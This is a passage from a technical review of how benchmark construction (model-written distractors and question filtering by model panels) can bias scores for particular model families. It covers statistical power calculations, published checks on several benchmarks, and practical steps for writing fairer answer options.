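The appendix doesn't give the number of questions, so it is hard to judge how much of this is chance. All 49 scores in the full table are whole percentages, which could mean 100 questions per set or could be rounding. With 100 independent questions per set, the estimates of +2.5, +2 and +4.5 would have standard errors of 5 to 7 points, so none would be distinguishable from zero. The 39-point gap between Claude's two estimates would still be more than five standard errors, which is too large to be chance.

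Claude-4-Sonnet's score of 49% on GPT's questions causes much of the trouble. Every other model scored at least 74% on them. *PolicyLLM* also reports a rank correlation of only 0.34 between the seven models' scores on GPT's questions and their scores on the baseline, and treats this as proof that tests from a single generator are biased. Without Claude-4-Sonnet, the correlation is 0.84.

The Claude results show signs of an error. The models also took sets to which two of the three generators contributed. On these sets, the five models from other families always scored between their scores on the two generators' separate sets, or at most 2 points outside that range. Claude-4-Sonnet scored 69% on Claude's set and 89% on Qwen's, but only 52% on a set by both. It scored 49% on GPT's set, but 85% on a set by Claude and GPT. This kind of pattern could come from software that failed to read some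 of Claude's answers, or from a mistake in the table.

The table contains at least two mistakes. The printed average for GPT-4o-mini is 82.67, but the seven scores in its row average 70.86. For Claude-4-Haiku, the printed average is 91.20, but the correct average is 65.14.

Even with perfect data, this experiment would not isolate the effect of the distractors. Each generator wrote its own questions, so the sets also differ in their stems and correct answers.

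### How many questions are enough

A difference of two differences combines the errors of four scores. If each score is near $p$ and comes from $N$ separate questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.9 points with 1,000 questions per score and 0.9 points with 10,000. These figures apply to the comparison with an outsider. Comparing two families with each other gives $2g$, so the standard error of $g$ is half as large.

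A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is about 2.8 times the standard error. With 1,000 questions per score, the comparison with an outsider would reliably detect only an effect of 8 points or more. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 16,500 questions per score.

Using the same stems in every version reduces these numbers considerably. A model that knows how slowly Venus rotates will probably get the planet item right whichever distractors it faces, and one that has no idea may get both versions wrong. Only the stems on which a model is right with one set of distractors and wrong with the other add noise to the comparison. If $f_A$ and $f_O$ are the shares of such stems for the relative and the outsider, the standard error is approximately

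$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{f_A + f_O}{N}}$$

With separate questions and 70% accuracy, the results would differ on 42% of pairs by chance. If they differ on only 17% of shared stems, the standard error with 1,000 stems falls from 2.9 to 1.8 points, the same as with nearly 2,500 separate questions per score. Detecting a 2-point effect then takes about 6,700 stems. Fewer are needed if a difficult set of distractors misleads both models on the same stems, because those changes cancel.

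*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which pairing made an analysis several times more powerful, and another which found that standard errors from typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. One common cause is counting repeated answers to a question as answers to different questions. To avoid this, an analyst can repeatedly draw random samples of whole stems, each with all its versions and answers, and recalculate the effect each time. The spread of the results gives the standard error.

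*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, calculates how many items are needed to detect a given difference. It can also simulate items that are hard for two models at once and correct for testing many comparisons. The correction matters when each family gets its own estimate. With six independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, there is a 26% chance that at least one looks significant.

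Another useful check is to run the analysis where the effect should be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by comparing two samples from the same model. Here, one generator can write two sets of distractors for the same stems, and the analysis can treat one set as if it came from another family. A clear "family effect" between the two sets would mean that something is wrong with the method.

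A non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is zero. With a standard error of 2.9 points, an estimate of zero is compatible with anything from a 6-point penalty to a 6-point advantage. A builder who wants to show that the effect is negligible should decide in advance what counts as negligible, say 2 points either way, and check that the whole confidence interval falls inside that range.

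### Why the number of families matters

More questions make the estimates more precise for the families in the experiment, but provide no information about other families. For the four families Awuni and colleagues used as judges, resampling the prompts gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4 points for the average bias. Treating those families as a random sample of all families widens the interval to about 3 to 10 points. The average also depended heavily on the Qwen judge, falling from 6.7 to 3.7 points when they removed it.

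Four families would be a fairly large number for a distractor experiment, since each needs a generator and at least two test-takers. With two families and no outsider, the design gives only one estimate of $g$, so it can't show how much the effect varies between families.

Adding more models from the same family helps less than it seems to. Zotos and colleagues found that Qwen models write very similar distractors, so using three of them as generators would be closer to repeating one experiment than to running three independent ones. Families can also be related, for example when one developer trains a model on another's output. Some of the models treated as outsiders would then share part of the effect, so the comparison would underestimate it.

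## What published checks on real benchmarks show

Four benchmarks have a published check for a family effect, and none of their developers reports a clear effect. Only the check on NEST, a test of video understanding, directly measured how models respond to distractors from their own family, and it could have missed an effect of two or three points. The checks on MMLU-Pro, AutoConverter and ATAD provide much weaker evidence.

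### MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro in 2024 from MMLU questions that were not easy for small models and from science and maths problems with worked solutions or short answers. GPT-4-Turbo turned many of these problems into multiple-choice items by extracting a short answer from the solution and writing three distractors. It then wrote six more distractors to expand the items from four options to ten. An MMLU item can therefore contain six distractors by GPT-4-Turbo, and an item from the largest outside source, a website of solved problems, can contain nine.

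Gemini 1.5 Pro then checked all the options for false distractors, and human experts reviewed the ones it flagged. The experts recorded 2,266 cases, 1,953 of them in items from MMLU, and removed the faulty options. This left 17% of the 12,032 questions with fewer than ten options. A false distractor could still have remained if both GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini classified it as wrong, and any model that made the same error would score higher as a result.

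Wang and colleagues say only one thing about the family effect, that GPT-4-Turbo "does not gain additional advantage" from the added options. They give no figures and don't describe the experiment, so readers cannot tell how large an advantage it would have detected. The added options might still have lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score, and the claim doesn't cover related models such as GPT-4o.

The published scores allow a rough check. In the simple choice model, going from three distractors to nine equally tempting ones lowers every language model's log-odds of answering correctly by ln 3, or about 1.10. If GPT-4-Turbo found its own distractors easier to reject, its log-odds should have fallen by less than those of other models.

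| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 63.7% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% | 1.09 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4% | 55.7% | 1.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.7% | 35.4% | 1.12 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.4% | 33.7% | 1.18 |

GPT-4-Turbo's score fell the most, which looks like a penalty of 3 or 4 points, but the score of its close relative, GPT-4o, fell the least. These results are for models that reasoned before answering. When the models answered directly, the scores of both GPT models fell more than those of the other three.

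The comparison is also unreliable because the questions changed along with the options. About 93% of the engineering questions come from the website of solved problems, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote nearly all of their distractors. It scored 35.9% on engineering, against 48.4% for Claude 3 Opus. On law, where every question comes from MMLU, the two models scored 51.2% and 53.5%. The wider gap on engineering would fit a penalty that grows with the number of same-family distractors, but GPT-4o had the best engineering score of the models listed, 55.0%. GPT-4-Turbo may simply have been worse at long calculations.

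No later study appears to have tested the claim. *ABCD* changed the order of MMLU-Pro's options and found that many models scored highest with the original order. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) changed the number of wrong options from one to nine and found only a slight drop in accuracy for most models. Neither study changed who wrote the options.

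If people or an unrelated model wrote new distractors for all 12,032 MMLU-Pro stems, comparing GPT-4-Turbo with one model from another family could detect an effect as small as about 1.5 points. This assumes that switching between the old and new distractors changes whether each model answers correctly on 17% of stems.

### Three generators for AutoConverter

AutoConverter, the system that writes distractors for questions about images, normally runs on GPT-4o. To find out whether this biases the results, Zhang and colleagues also ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave the three versions to a range of models and compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's correlation:

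$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on two versions. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.90 across three data sets, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the choice of generator does not introduce significant bias.

As with Byun and Choi's ranking of 21 models, a high correlation is weak evidence against a family effect, because any one model has little effect on the correlation. For example, the results table for VMCBench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built with AutoConverter, lists 33 models, with GPT-4o second at 80.3%.

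Suppose GPT-4o lost 3 points. At 77.3% it would drop to fifth, behind Molmo-72B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and would no longer be the best closed model. Its rank would change by three places and the ranks of the three models that overtook it by one each, so the squared differences would add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The correlation with the original ranking would be

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{33 \times 1088} = 0.998$$

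To bring the correlation down to 0.90 on its own, GPT-4o would have to lose about 23 points and fall to 26th place.

The reported 0.90 does not show a family effect either. Models with similar scores can swap places by chance, and different generators may write harder distractors for different kinds of question. The correlation also depends on the number of models. With only ten, the same fall from second to fifth would give 0.93. A useful baseline would be the correlation between model rankings on two sets of distractors from the same generator.

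Scores can differ even when the rank correlation is perfect. The two versions of GPT-4o gave written answers grades that were 6% apart, but ranked all 12 models identically.

The experiment was close to one that could answer the question. AutoConverter keeps the original stem and key, so the three versions should differ only in their distractors, unlike the question sets in *PolicyLLM*. If the three generators and some of their relatives also took all three versions, their separate scores, unlike an average correlation, would be enough to calculate a difference of two differences for each family.

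### Which wrong options Qwen models choose

NEST, a benchmark by Huynh and colleagues, covers young children's interactions. Some of its questions ask how one person in a short clip responds to another. For these, human annotators watched the clip without sound and wrote down what happened and a plausible reaction that did not. Qwen3-VL-32B received five frames, the question, the correct answer and other labels, and wrote two more distractors.

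NEST is the most direct of the four checks because each item contains both human-written and Qwen-written wrong answers. Qwen models did not avoid Qwen's options. The human-written distractor accounted for 21.0% of their errors, compared with 22.9% of other models' errors.

The check could have detected strong avoidance. If the pull of the Qwen options were half a unit lower for Qwen models than for others, the human option would have drawn about 33% of Qwen models' errors, not 21%. Based on the standard error calculated earlier, the comparison could reliably detect an effect on accuracy of about 3 points, or slightly more because that standard error is probably too small.

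A larger effect could still go undetected if it changed the pull of all three distractors equally. Suppose the key has a pull of 1, the human distractor 0 and each of the two Qwen distractors 0.52. The model gets 38.4% of such items right and chooses the human distractor in 22.9% of its errors. If the pull of every distractor rises by 0.3, accuracy drops to 31.6%, but the human distractor's share of the errors stays at 22.9%.

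Another of Huynh and colleagues' experiments partly fills this gap. They also gave the models the questions and options without the video. On the public part of NEST, these are the average scores for the same type of question, grouping the models by name:

| Models | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen models | 41.6% | 52.7% |
| Eleven others | 41.3% | 46.7% |

The Qwen models did better than other models when they could see the clip, but no better when they had to guess the answer from the text alone. An ability to recognize Qwen's writing should have helped them most without the video. This is only mild evidence against such an advantage, since the individual Qwen models' scores without video ranged from 28.5% to 49.7%.

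False distractors are unlikely to explain much of the result. Human experts answered 94.0% of a sample of these questions correctly, while the models scored about 49%.

A more serious problem is deciding which models are related, and the published comparison doesn't list the ones it counts as the Qwen family. Six of the 17 models have Qwen in their names, including the generator, so the figure for Qwen models combines the generator's results on its own distractors with the results of other Qwen models. Several others, including MiniCPM-V 4.5, Keye-VL 1.5 and the three InternVL3.5 models, are built on a Qwen language model. If Huynh and colleagues counted these as unrelated, the comparison understates any family effect.

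### ATAD's Bias Index

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* introduces ATAD, a benchmark in which a model writes short text puzzles, such as a paragraph with one sentence that doesn't belong, and makes them harder until a model fails to solve them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.3 70B each produced a set of 700 puzzles, and twelve models from the same four families attempted all four sets.

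The paper's Bias Index, the mean accuracy of the generator's family minus that of all other models, makes no allowance for ability, so a weak family gets a negative value on any test. Take two invented families that each write a test:

| Test-takers | Test by the weak family | Test by the strong family |
|---|---|---|
| Weak family | 50% | 50% |
| Strong family | 70% | 70% |

The index is 50 − 70 = −20 for the weak family and 70 − 50 = +20 for the strong one. But no model's score depends on who wrote the test, so the family effect is zero. The index can also hide a real effect, since a weak family with a large advantage on its own test could have an index of zero.

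The printed values do not match those calculated from the paper's own accuracy table. They are all close to zero, which is presented in the paper as confirmation that no family has an advantage. The next table shows the printed index, the index recalculated from those accuracies, and the average gap between the same models and the other models on the other three sets. Subtracting that gap removes most of the difference in ability.

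| Family | Printed index | Recalculated index | Gap on other families' puzzles | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.5 | +13.9 | +7.5 | +6.4 |
| Gemini | −0.2 | −4.8 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Claude | +2.0 | −9.1 | −6.1 | −3.0 |
| LLaMA | −0.6 | +4.3 | −3.0 | +7.3 |

The flaw in the index affects Claude's score of −9.1. Claude models averaged below the rest on all four sets, so about two-thirds of that score is unrelated to who wrote the puzzles. Most of the weakness comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which averaged 7% on a five-choice task where guessing would give 20%. The older Claude 3 Haiku averaged 61% on the same task, so software may have misread the newer model's answers.

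The adjusted effects average about +2 points, but they vary so much between families that the standard error is nearly 3 points. They also vary within families. LLaMA's +7.3 comes from a gain of about 17 points for LLaMA 3.1 8B, while LLaMA 3.3 70B, which wrote the puzzles, lost about 2 points.

With 700 puzzles per set and accuracy near 50%, comparing one related model with one unrelated model would reliably detect only effects of about 11 percentage points or more. Averaging over several models helps, but even a clear result would provide little evidence about distractors, because each generator wrote whole puzzles and only two of the seven puzzle types have a separate list of answer options.

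*Beyond Reactivity* (2025) studies AI agents that look for problems to solve. Its "distractors" are irrelevant material that an agent has to ignore, not answer options. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.951 at finding the relevant material when GPT-5-mini had generated the data, 0.882 when GPT-4.1 had, and 0.564 when Claude Sonnet 4 had. GPT-5 was the only test-taker, so the gap could reflect a family advantage, or Claude's data could have been harder for every model.

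### The four checks compared

| Benchmark | Design | Direction found | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4-Turbo tested on options it had added; no details published | No advantage, according to its developers | Nothing that readers can verify |
| AutoConverter | Three generators wrote distractors; researchers compared the model rankings | None reported | A large reshuffling of the whole ranking |
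| NEST | Human and Qwen distractors in the same items; researchers compared the errors | Slight penalty or no effect | Strong avoidance of Qwen's distractors by Qwen models on this test |
| ATAD | Mean accuracy of the generator's family minus that of all others, on whole puzzles | Differs between families | Very little, because the index mixes ability with the family effect |

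## Keeping questions because a model got them wrong

Benchmark builders often try candidate questions on a model and keep only the ones it gets wrong. This makes a test harder without anyone having to write harder questions, but it lowers that model's score and can also lower the scores of other models in the same family. These lower scores can occur even if people wrote every option, so they are easy to mistake for an effect of same-family distractors.

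### How selection creates a penalty

Suppose models A, R and O each answer 70 of 100 candidate questions correctly. R belongs to A's family and O does not. The benchmark's builder keeps only the 30 questions A got wrong. R gets 60% of these wrong and O gets 40% wrong.

| Model | Score on the 30 kept questions | Score on the 70 discarded questions | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 70% |
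| R (relative) | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| O (outsider) | 60% | 74% | 70% |

The three models are equally able, but on the finished test R scores 20 points below O, and A scores zero. This can happen even if R and A choose different wrong options, as long as they fail the same questions, so error agreement is not quite the right measure here.

The earlier formula for shared errors gives a rough estimate of the gap. If two models have the same error rate $p$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the second model's score on the questions the first one failed is $(1-p)(1-\rho)$. Gorbett and colleagues' correlations for true-or-false claims are 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With those correlations and a 30% error rate, a model from the same family would score 44.8% and one from a different family 51.8%, a gap of 7 points.

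Builders can also select distractors by how often they fool a model. For the planet item, a Qwen model could write twenty wrong answers, and the builder could keep the three that most often tempt a Llama model. Llama models would then probably do worse, although no Llama model wrote any of the distractors. In a crossed design, if each generator filters its own distractors, a penalty caused by the filtering will look like one caused by the writing.

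*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) selected distractors this way, using a method it introduced called adversarial filtering. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each video caption. The method then repeatedly replaced the endings that a group of small classifiers could spot, until the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) therefore repeated the filtering process for *HellaSwag*, using BERT-Large as the filter and OpenAI's first GPT model to write the wrong answers. BERT-Large scored only 47.3% on the new test, still the highest of any model tested. A model can rank first on a test filtered against it, so its rank alone does not show how much the filtering lowered its score.

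### Eighteen models as filters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how the choice of filtering model affects scores. They used 18 models to filter four existing data sets, two that test whether one sentence follows from another and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. All 18 models then answered the remaining questions.

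Stronger filters left harder questions. On MNLI, one of the sentence sets, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After the strongest model had filtered it, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also changed with the filter. Some of this was probably noise, because scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few answers could move a model several places.

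When a model took a test that it had filtered itself, it nearly always fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. The strongest had little room to rise, but those in the middle could have moved either way, so noise is a less likely explanation here. The filter and the test-taker were separately fine-tuned copies of the same base model, so the result doesn't show how far the penalty extends to larger or smaller models in the same family.

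Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool a model. On two rounds written to fool RoBERTa-Large, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below that.

### Selecting faulty questions

Filtering also tended to keep disputed questions. Five people had labelled each item in the two sentence sets, and they agreed less about the remaining items as the filter got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

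Questions with wrong answer keys are especially likely to be kept, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and a model fails all 20 along with 10% of the other 980. The builder keeps 118 questions, and the share with wrong keys rises from 2% to 17%. If a stronger model fails only 5% of the correctly keyed questions, the share rises to 29%, so stronger models require more careful checking of the keys.

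*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, used a strict filter of this kind. It kept exact-answer questions only if every model on a panel of leading models got them wrong, and multiple-choice questions only if at most one model answered them correctly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the set and found 16 whose official answers were wrong or physically impossible. Without a similar review of the rejected questions, nobody can say how many of these errors are due to the filter. But faulty questions are also common in other physics tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert audit of six such tests, attributes 63% of the error cases it examined to flaws in the benchmarks.

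### What one vote on a panel does

Many benchmark builders now have a panel of models vote by answering each question, and keep the questions that few of the models answer correctly. Li (2026) proved in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a panel member's own vote can never raise its score if the evaluator scores the same answers that were counted as votes.

Suppose an outside model takes A's seat on the panel. The change affects only questions on which the other votes leave the result open and the two models disagree. A's vote keeps the questions that A fails and removes the ones it answers correctly, so A can only lose. Its penalty, compared with having the outsider on the panel, is

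$$\text{penalty} = \frac{e\,s + l\,(1-s)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions kept when A votes, and $s$ is A's score on the questions kept when the outsider votes instead. The number of questions kept only with A's vote is $e$, and the number kept only with the outsider's is $l$. If $n$ is 100, $s$ is 50%, and $e$ and $l$ are both 5, A loses 5 points.

Li measured these penalties by drawing random panels from models with published answers. On MMLU, having a vote lowered a member's score by an average of 6.48 points on panels of eight models and 1.03 points on panels of 64. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the drop was about 4 points with eight models. When the same models answered the same tasks from a different prompt, their scores still fell by 1.24 points, even though those answers did not count as votes. About a third of the penalty therefore carried over to new answers from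 the same model.

Non-voting models from the same family as a voting model lost less. Li compared eight-model BigCodeBench panels that had four models from one family with panels that had only one model from that family. Family members that never voted scored 0.66 points lower with the four-relative panels (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The comparison doesn't measure how much having one relative on the panel lowered their scores.

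### MMLU-Pro's filter

MMLU-Pro also used a panel. Before GPT-4-Turbo added any options, Wang and colleagues removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small open models had answered correctly. Four of the eight models came from one family, Llama 2. The others were Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, and two Yi models.

Li looked for a penalty using the original four-option versions of the surviving questions, which did not include GPT-4-Turbo's distractors. Five of the eight panel models had published answers. On the surviving questions, they lost 1.68 points more than other models of similar overall accuracy (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97). Llama 2 13B lost 5.36 points and Llama 2 7B lost 2.02, while Yi-6B gained 1.06.

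The filter may also have affected models that other developers trained from Llama 2. Among 154 models, Li found 36 pairs whose order clearly reversed on the surviving questions. In every pair, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2 7B or 13B. However, Wang and colleagues' experts also removed questions after the vote, and Li could not separate their choices from the panel's. On MMLU-Pro's own questions, the estimated penalty was similar, at 1.57 points, but about 14% of comparison groups of other models showed a gap at least as large.

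The effect on the wider ranking was small. Among 35 models that scored clearly above guessing, not counting descendants of the panel models, 7 of 595 pairs changed order. Random sets of questions typically changed the order of 1 to 8 pairs. None of the panel models was a GPT model, so there is no reason to expect this filter to penalize GPT-4-Turbo.

### M-GATE's family-blind subsets

*M-GATE* provides the clearest evidence that selecting questions that models got wrong can lower the scores of related models. Its grammar test asks whether a sentence contains an error, with 100 sentences in each of 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote the sentences, and the test included only those that at least two of five models misjudged. The five models came from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

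The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ is the number of faulty sentences that the model flags, and $FN$ is the number it misses. $TN$ is the number of correct sentences that it accepts, and $FP$ is the number it flags. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0. If a model flags 35 of 50 faulty sentences and accepts 35 of 50 correct ones, its MCC is (35 × 35 − 15 × 15) / 2,500 = 0.4. With balanced errors like these, a change of 0.1 in MCC equals 5 percentage points of accuracy.

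To check for a family penalty, the test's developers formed a family-blind subset for each panel family. The Meta-blind subset, for example, contains only sentences that at least two of the four panel models from other developers got wrong, so these sentences would have qualified without Meta's model on the panel. Because each subset is easier than the full test, they compared the family's gain on its subset with the average gain of all other models.

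| Family | Panel model | Extra gain in MCC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.113 | 0.094 to 0.133 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.069 | 0.058 to 0.079 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.068 | 0.060 to 0.077 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.022 | 0.013 to 0.032 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.014 | −0.021 to −0.006 |

A positive figure means the full test had put the family at a disadvantage. Excluding the panel models, the gain was +0.116 for Meta (0.090 to 0.144) and +0.058 for DeepSeek (0.047 to 0.068). Grok 4.1 Fast was not in the ranking, so xAI's entire gain came from other xAI models. Meta's disadvantage corresponds to roughly 6 percentage points of accuracy.

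Google's gain was smaller than the usual uncertainty in a single model's score, and OpenAI's models did slightly worse on their blind subset. One possible reason is that GPT-4o is much older than most of the OpenAI models in the ranking, so they may no longer share its weaknesses.

The subsets probably don't remove all of a panel model's influence. The developers preferred sentences that had fooled more of the panel, choosing 81% of those that fooled three models but only 62% of those that fooled two. A sentence that fooled two other models was therefore more likely to enter the test if it also fooled Llama 4 Maverick. The real penalties may be larger than the table shows. The intervals reflect only the choice of sentences, not how much the effect would vary among other models from the same families.

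### What each remedy costs

Builders can select questions with models that they don't plan to rank. Then no ranked model's own errors affect which questions are kept, but the xAI result shows that the selection can still lower the scores of the selecting models' relatives, so builders should leave those relatives out of the ranking too. If the ranking includes most leading families, the models left to select questions may be weak and let many easy ones through. For their rescored benchmarks, Zheng and Yang instead chose items using the answers of models from half the developers and scored models from the other half, so one set of items can rank only half of the developers.

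A panel with one vote per family avoids the imbalance in MMLU-Pro's filter, but it requires running several models on every candidate question, and the result may still be uneven. *M-GATE* gave five families one vote each, yet Meta's models lost much more than Google's. Adding models at random isn't enough either, because larger panels also include more relatives. As Li's MMLU panels grew, the part of the penalty due to a member's own vote shrank, but the part due to its relatives did not shrink with it.

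Requiring models from several families to fail a question prevents one model's weaknesses from determining the test, but fewer questions qualify. In the first example, only 12 of the 100 questions are failed by both A and O, so a builder who requires both to fail needs 2.5 times as many candidates as one who uses A alone. Both models then score zero, and any family without a model on the panel has an advantage. Questions that models from every family get wrong are also more likely to have wrong answer keys, so people need to check them before adding them to the test.

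Publishing scores on family-blind subsets lets readers see the penalty. The builder must record every panel model's answer to every candidate, and the subsets are smaller than the full test. *M-GATE* kept between 2,196 and 2,405 of its 3,000 sentences. Each family also has a different subset, so a Meta model's score on the Meta-blind subset isn't comparable with a DeepSeek model's score on the DeepSeek-blind one. A fair comparison needs both models' scores on the same subset, preferably one that neither family helped to select. Nobody can currently do this for MMLU-Pro, because the panel's individual votes are not available.

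## How to write distractors that limit the effect

No study has tested a complete procedure for limiting the family effect. The eight steps below draw on remedies that researchers have tried separately, mostly on tests written entirely by machines, and on precautions that follow from the mechanisms described earlier. The early steps matter most because they prevent problems that the later steps can only detect.

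### 1. Decide whether the item needs options

Asking a question without answer options removes any family effect from distractors. A builder can ask the planet question this way because it has a one-word answer, and then check whether the response is Venus. Guessing also becomes harder, because there are eight planets to choose from instead of four.

Open questions were long impractical because their answers were hard to grade. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that recent models can grade open answers cheaply and accurately if they have the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Venus", for example, the grader only has to decide whether "the second planet from the Sun" means the same thing, without judging whether Venus is correct.

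This requires a grading run and longer responses from every test-taker. It can also replace one family effect with another, because the grader may score models from its own family too generously. The builder should have people regrade a sample of answers from each family, and replace the grader if its mistakes favour its own family.

Removing the answer options may have little effect on model rankings. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a test in which six models answered the same 150 news questions with five options and with none. The main patterns held, including which models did better, although accuracy with options was an upper bound on accuracy without them. But a score of 70% on 150 questions has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so this comparison could easily miss a shift of a few points for one model family.

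Some questions, such as those asking for the best explanation of a result, have no short answer to check. A test builder can also decide item by item whether to use multiple choice. *BizCompass* (2026), a business test, makes a question multiple choice only if its scores for "conceptual clarity" and "misconception potential" add up to at least 9.0, and leaves the rest open-ended.

### 2. Choose where the wrong answers come from

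If the planet item needs options, the safest source of distractors is a record of mistakes people have made. A teacher could ask a few hundred students the open question and use their most common wrong answers. Each of these answers reflects a real confusion, and no model from a tested family wrote them.

Collecting such records is expensive. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, used 444 training questions from a South Korean learning platform, answered by an average of about 400 to 1,100 students each, depending on the subject. They trained a small model to predict which of two distractors more students would choose, then used its rankings to train a distractor generator. On new questions, the ranking model was right 67.5% of the time, compared with at most 64.9% for GPT-4o and 50% for chance.

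Training a generator on student data doesn't remove its ties to existing model families. Lee and colleagues started from a Mistral model and trained it partly on distractors and explanations written by GPT-4o, so it is tied to two families that a benchmark builder might want to rank. D-GEN, Byun and Choi's generator, is likewise based on a Llama model.

Distractors based on human mistakes may also be too easy for models to reject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that models are poor at predicting which wrong options people will choose. In one example, a small Qwen model gave almost no probability to a distractor that many students had chosen. If hardly any of the tested models choose the recorded human mistakes, the builder needs another source of distractors.

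Generating distractors by rule is an alternative that takes less work where errors follow a pattern. A student who forgets to invert the divisor will calculate 1/3 ÷ 1/2 as 1/6 instead of 2/3, and a short program can apply the same error to thousands of fractions. For the planet item, the builder could choose the planet with the longest time between sunrises (Mercury), the one with the longest year (Neptune) and the largest one (Jupiter), which may attract people who assume that big planets turn slowly. Rules work only for subjects whose typical errors someone has already described.

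The next choice is a generator from a family that won't be ranked, but it may be weaker than the ranked models or have learned from their output. Adding its family to the ranking later would also bring back the original problem. If all the good generators belong to ranked families, the builder should use several, as in step 3.

Whichever model writes the distractors should be given the worked solution and should reason before answering. In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write distractors for 429 school maths questions without giving them the answer. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered directly, an average of 0.39 of its distractors per question were in fact correct answers, and it reproduced 34% of the human-written distractors. When it reasoned first, these figures were 0.02 and 52%. Adding the correct solution to the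 prompt improved the match with human distractors by another 8%. Even then, the models missed close to half of the mistakes that experts chose to include.

### 3. Give every item one distractor from each family

Many builders now use several generators, but choose among them at random. PolicyBench, the policy test in *PolicyLLM*, fills its four-option items with a loop:

1. Pick a model at random from a pool.
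2. Show it the question, with the correct answer listed as a previous wrong answer.
3. Ask it for a different answer.
4. If the response is new and doesn't match the key, add it to the distractors.
5. Repeat with the longer list of "wrong" answers until there are three distractors, then shuffle the options.

For the planet item, the first model would see that Venus is "wrong" and might answer Mercury. The next would see both Venus and Mercury and might answer Neptune.

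The false premise should keep distractors free of signs of deliberate falsehood, such as an added "always", that models from the same family might recognise. The algorithm in the paper specifies another incorrect answer, but the printed prompt instructs the model to answer from its own knowledge and avoid the listed mistakes. A model following that prompt therefore attempts a correct answer.

For the same reason, the loop collects each model's second-best answers. If related models rank answers alike, these are the distractors they are most likely to choose. The loop therefore makes one cause of a family advantage less likely, but one cause of a family penalty more likely.

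The loop can also produce distractors that are correct answers. If the stem asked which planet has the longest day, a model that wasn't allowed to answer Venus would probably answer Mercury, which would also be correct. And if the key is wrong, the model may supply the true answer, which would then count as a distractor. Outside experts judged 96.1% of the keys correct in a sample of 120 PolicyBench questions, so wrong keys could affect a few percent of items.

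Choosing a family at random for each distractor also leaves some items with distractors from only one family. With three equally likely families and three distractors per item, this happens in 3 of 27 cases, or 11% of items. Another 67% have two distractors from one family and one from another, and only 22% have one from each family. Over a large test, the numbers of distractors from each family even out, but the single-family items remain and may by chance cluster in one subject.

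Taking a fixed number of distractors from each model avoids this. In *Proof2Hybrid* (2025), a method for turning mathematical proofs into test items, five models from different developers each write six flawed versions of every statement. The method then picks two of each model's versions at random and removes duplicates. For the planet item, a builder could take Mercury from a Llama model, Neptune from a Qwen model and Jupiter from a Gemma model.

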